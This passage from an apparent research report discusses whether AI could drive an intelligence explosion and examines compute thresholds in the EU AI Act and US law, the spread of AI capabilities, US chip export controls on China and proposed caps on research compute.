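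Naam is more sceptical. He estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply less than 2 times. Much of this gap could come from different estimates of how much AI helps researchers today. Cunningham and colleagues use a figure of 4×, but technical workers in a METR survey they cite reported productivity gains of 1.4× to 2×. With those gains, their method gives only 2 to 4 per cent a point, and the feedback would need to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range. The survey may understate the effect inside leading companies, because the respondents weren't necessarily using the best internal models.

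An experiment by METR also suggests that AI agents run out of ideas sooner than people do. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, the small model used in the public speedrun. Each 1 per cent improvement by human contributors cost roughly $2,500. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The agents' result comes from a single run on one heavily optimised program, so it is only weak evidence about research on new designs.

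### More researchers or better ones

The standard models treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies some number of first-year students could together outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He thinks this is implausible and separates progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Efficiency is how much research AI systems can do with a given amount of compute on tasks they can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks they can perform at all.

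An explosion requires AI to improve in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, AI that can do half of all research tasks can raise total output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited compute. If only capability improves, the same compute is spread over more and more tasks. He therefore calculates two returns, similar to r, and both have to exceed 1.

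His central estimate is 3.45 for capability, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he varied all the inputs within their uncertainty, 49 per cent of the simulations produced an explosion. That leaves the question largely open, and the uncertainty comes largely from the speed of efficiency progress. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of the fastest fifth did.

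The 49 per cent doesn't account for Ho's bottleneck. Tadepalli models only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for training or experiments could stop progress. Including those limits would probably lower the figure.

Naam raises a different doubt about large numbers of AI researchers in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* He argues that running more agents in parallel helps solve many problems faster but does much less to solve harder ones, and that the benefit for hard problems shrinks very quickly as agents are added. This supports Tadepalli's view that quantity cannot replace quality. Naam says, however, that he has less experimental data than he would like and that the returns may change.

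### Data that would decide the dispute

AI companies hold most of the data needed for forecasting, and Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) argues for publishing it. The rate of efficiency progress would be the most valuable figure. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing it would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs combined.

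A company could measure the rate the way Davidson describes, by training its new methods at the previous year's scale, and could also train them at several smaller scales. If the new methods keep most of their advantage in the smaller runs, scale-dependence is a minor correction and Davidson is right. If the advantage mostly disappears, r is much lower than published estimates, and Ho's bottleneck is probably real.

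Estimates of r also require the growth of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much of their research budget goes to staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and found no public data on the last. A company could learn how well labour can replace experimental compute by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of people. An even cheaper option is for companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also argues that experiments are now the best way to get better evidence.

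The remaining unknown is how much each improvement in AI capability adds to research. Whether acceleration sustains itself depends on the benefit of one more point on the capability index, which surveys of AI's overall usefulness can't measure. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial in which researchers work with models of different capability. A gain of 2 per cent per point would support Naam's view. A gain of 15 per cent per point would meet the threshold if algorithms improve 3× a year, but would fall well short if the true rate at constant compute is 1.5×.

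## What follows for regulation, export controls and the spread of capabilities

If compute largely determines who can build the most capable models, governments can influence AI development by controlling chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms, for four reasons. Large clusters are hard to hide, since one with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Officials can count chips and add up their speed. And very few companies make them. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A published algorithm, by contrast, is very easy to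 copy. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

This argument doesn't depend on the accounting claim. If a frontier model requires both 10²⁶ FLOP and excellent methods, a government can stop a developer from building one by withholding either, whatever share of past gains each explains, and chips are easier to withhold. But the argument does require that developers can't make up for missing chips with better methods, which is close to the counterfactual claim.

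Sastry and colleagues want regulators to oversee training because finished models are harder to control. A single copy needs little hardware to run, and thieves can steal the weights. Compute controls work best when a capability takes a lot of compute, compute is expensive and training requires a large data centre. All three conditions are weakening as methods improve, chips get cheaper and engineers learn to split a training run across several sites. Compute controls also work poorly for specialised models. AlphaFold 2 took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, and a model that helped to design pathogens might not need much more.

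### Thresholds in law

Under Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024) write in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the Commission can change this threshold without full parliamentary approval.

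President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since used the same threshold in their laws on frontier models.

Laws also have to define which compute counts. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute. That reason is much weaker now that developers use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning. Recital 111 of the AI Act also counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data.

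A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as compute gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. Meanwhile, better methods let developers match the capabilities of older models with less compute, so equally capable models begin to appear below the threshold.

### How long a capability stays above the threshold

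Suppose a capability first requires C FLOP, the threshold is T, and the compute needed for the capability falls by a factor of g each year. The capability stays above the threshold for

ln(C/T) / ln g years.

| Compute needed at first (FLOP) | Threshold (FLOP) | Time above it if the need falls 3× a year | If it falls 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 8 months | 4 months |
| 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 25 months | 12 months |
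| 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 50 months | 24 months |
| 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ | 25 months | 12 months |

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is close to the first row. DeepSeek-V3 outperformed it 21 months later with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-4's compute and a third of the EU threshold. The compute needed to match GPT-4's capabilities had therefore fallen by at least 2.9× a year.

This calculation should use estimates of how fast developers catch up with old scores. At Aaron Scher's median of 16× a year, the compute needed for a capability falls from ten times the threshold to below it in 10 months. Distillation is one reason for such high rates. Recital 111 would count the compute a teacher model uses to write a student model's training text, but the recital's examples don't include the compute used to train the teacher. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*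 points out that distilling a model to stay below the threshold may not work, because Article 51(1)(a) also lets regulators classify models by other indicators and benchmarks.

Newer capabilities stay above a fixed compute threshold for longer. If training compute at the frontier grows 5× a year, a capability that first appears a year later initially needs five times as much compute. It then stays above the threshold about 18 months longer if the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 3× a year, or 8 months longer if it falls 10×. A fixed threshold can therefore cover the frontier for many years while older capabilities keep dropping below it.

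### Are thresholds worth having?

Sara Hooker thinks that compute thresholds, as governments have designed them, are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She cites evidence that small models keep overtaking large ones, and notes that training compute leaves out test-time compute, which can greatly change what a model can do. Researchers are also bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, and governments have not explained in any of the policies why the threshold should be 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, occur in models far below either threshold.

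Heim and Koessler agree that compute is only a crude proxy for risk. But regulators need to decide which models to examine before anyone knows what they can do. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using the compute threshold as a first filter. A model that crosses it has to be tested, and the results help determine which restrictions apply. They say Hooker's essay lacks nuance about this role and describes existing laws inaccurately.

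Other researchers support this limited use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) advises against using compute thresholds to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that requiring developers to register large models has little downside, and that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well.

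The filter argument answers the complaint that many models above the threshold are harmless well, since testing can clear them. It is less convincing about capable models below the threshold, which would not be selected for testing. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that the frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 looks like an exception, since its training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. Compute is therefore more useful for ruling out the many models far from the frontier than for ranking the few near it.

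Regulators may need to change the threshold, but it isn't obvious whether they should raise or lower it. Better methods are a reason to lower it, because they let the same amount of compute produce a more capable model each year. But if testing shows that models just above the threshold are safe, or if the threshold starts to burden many small companies, regulators have reason to raise it. Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts to the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index.

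A compute threshold that rises with the frontier keeps the number of regulated models manageable, but older capabilities fall below it sooner. If the threshold rises 5× a year while the compute needed for a capability falls 3× a year, the ratio of that compute to the threshold shrinks by a factor of 15 each year. A capability that starts at ten times the threshold then falls below it in 10 months, rather than the 25 months it would take with a fixed threshold. A rising threshold therefore suits a regulator worried about capabilities nobody has seen before much better than one worried about a specific known danger.

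Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that thresholds give developers another reason to find ways to use less compute. Sastry and colleagues expect thresholds to have little additional effect on this, because developers already have a strong incentive to get more out of the compute they have.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

Falling compute requirements help small developers catch up, but they also help the largest developers improve their own models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls these the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper to reach. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better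 model.

Suppose methods improve 3× a year and a dollar buys 49 per cent more computation each year, so effective compute per dollar grows about 4.5× a year. A company spends $1 billion to train the first model with some dangerous capability. A company with $10 million can train an equally capable model after about three years, and a group with $100,000 can after about six. By the time the second company catches up, the first can get 100 times as much effective compute for the same $1 billion. If it has also raised its spending by 3.5× a year, it has about 4,700 times as much.

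Regulators can use studies of how fast the price of reaching a given score falls to estimate how quickly a known capability will spread, and studies of the frontier to estimate where new capabilities will appear. A government can track the frontier well by watching a handful of companies and still have little control over the spread of capabilities those companies had three years ago.

How much this matters depends on the kind of danger. In cybersecurity, defenders may be able to use the best models to find weaknesses before attackers with older models do. Pilz and colleagues warn that in biology, even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Once an older model is good enough to cause serious harm in biology, a better model may give little protection.

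Pilz and colleagues therefore see the time between discovery and spread as a chance to prepare. They want large developers to test for dangerous capabilities and share the results with governments, which can then build defences or restrict the most dangerous capabilities. That time may be much shorter than three years. Epoch AI has found that open models small enough to run on a personal computer reach frontier capabilities in less than a year, and a developer that publishes its model's weights removes the delay.

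The leaders' advantage can also shrink when models already do a task almost perfectly. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a better model is hardly more useful and small developers can catch up. On other tasks, the gap may widen because leading companies publish less about their methods than they used to. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

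### Export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. If compute determines who leads, Chinese developers should fall behind, but perhaps not very far. With equally good methods, a country with a tenth of the leader's training compute would lag by 7 to 10 months. A chip shortage should affect the use of AI more directly, because a country with a tenth of the chips can run about a tenth as many copies of a given model at once.

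The record so far is compatible with this. Chinese developers have stayed within about a year of the frontier while using less training compute. But this doesn't clearly show what they can do without American chips, because chips have been smuggled into China and Chinese companies have rented computing power in other countries. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh also cites a claim on X by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China.

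In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close the rental route. Under its main provision, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters anywhere now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule defines a large amount as more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. A cluster of that size would need about five months to train DeepSeek-V3. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that digitally linked data centres count together, so a provider can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several sites.

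The rule also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion to China. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports an exemption for systems used by online retailers and social media companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it is too early to see any results.

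If China lost a quarter of its compute and its largest training runs shrank in proportion, we estimate that its lag would grow by only four to six weeks. The effect could be larger if the rented clusters contain the best chips, or if companies also have to cut back on experiments. The lag would also increase by more than two months every year if Chinese training compute grew 3× a year and American training compute 5×, with methods improving 3× a year in both countries.

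People draw opposite conclusions from the record of export controls. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that many US lawmakers think the controls have been too weak and full of loopholes. On this view, China's progress is partly due to chips it was not supposed to have, and tighter rules would slow that progress. Jensen Huang, who was Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, has argued that selling more chips to China would benefit the United States.

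Critics also point to the incentives that export controls create. Hyperdimensional argues that they push Chinese researchers to use compute more efficiently, and Sastry and colleagues warn that over time China could build a chip industry that does not depend on the United States. That would leave the US with less control over chips. Barnett adds that rival countries already have enough hardware to develop new algorithms, so he doubts the controls will slow their research.

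A short lag doesn't settle this disagreement, because if compute drives progress, a moderate shortage should produce roughly that lag, and we don't know how large the shortage has been. If DePue's claim is true, it suggests that Chinese companies still consider the best chips worth getting despite the restrictions. It would also mean that we can learn little from their latest models about how well they could do without those chips.

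### Limiting research

Governments could also try to slow algorithmic progress itself, for example by limiting the compute available for experiments. Barnett describes two kinds of limit. A government could limit the compute each developer uses, for example to 10²¹ FLOP a month, and enforce this through central cloud services or counters built into the chips. Or it could limit the hardware each developer may own, for example to five H100s, and track chips through a registry.

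A cap of 10²¹ FLOP a month would do little to stop some important discoveries. It would allow all the experiments in the original Transformer paper to be run 25 times a month. But the training run that confirmed the Chinchilla proportions would take 48 years at that rate. Barnett expects researchers to adapt by looking for methods that suit small models. Since many innovations in his catalogue took little compute to develop, he also thinks governments would need to combine caps with other measures, such as legal restrictions on research.

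Strict caps would also require intrusive monitoring. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power, but a limit of five H100s would mean supervising university laboratories and small companies.

Governments could instead restrict the publication of new methods. This would mainly weaken the access effect, since large developers could keep using what they discover and small ones would have less to copy. Leading companies already keep many methods secret for commercial reasons, but methods still spread when employees change jobs or two teams make the same discovery. The failed attempt to restrict RSA suggests a legal ban would be hard to enforce.

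Forethought argues that restricting algorithms achieves little if training runs keep growing, because the advantage of the best new methods grows with scale, making them easier to notice. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM at today's scale, so someone would probably find it soon. This is a problem for the *AI 2040* scenario, in which governments slow algorithmic progress while training runs keep growing.

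If algorithmic gains depend strongly on scale, limiting training compute should work better than many people expect. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement to cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement's drafters also want to ban research on better algorithms, because they expect the compute needed for a given capability to keep falling 3× a year. At that rate, a run at the cap after ten years would match a run of about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods, over 100 times the compute used for Grok 3. But if efficiency improved only 1.5× a year once training runs stopped growing, it would match a run of about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5. The cap would then hold back capabilities for much longer, and the case for banning research would be weaker.

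The 1.5× figure comes from small pre-training experiments, however, and doesn't account for AI systems that speed up research on better methods or data. Developers could also distil the more capable models that already exist, which would let them get around part of the cap without discovering new algorithms.
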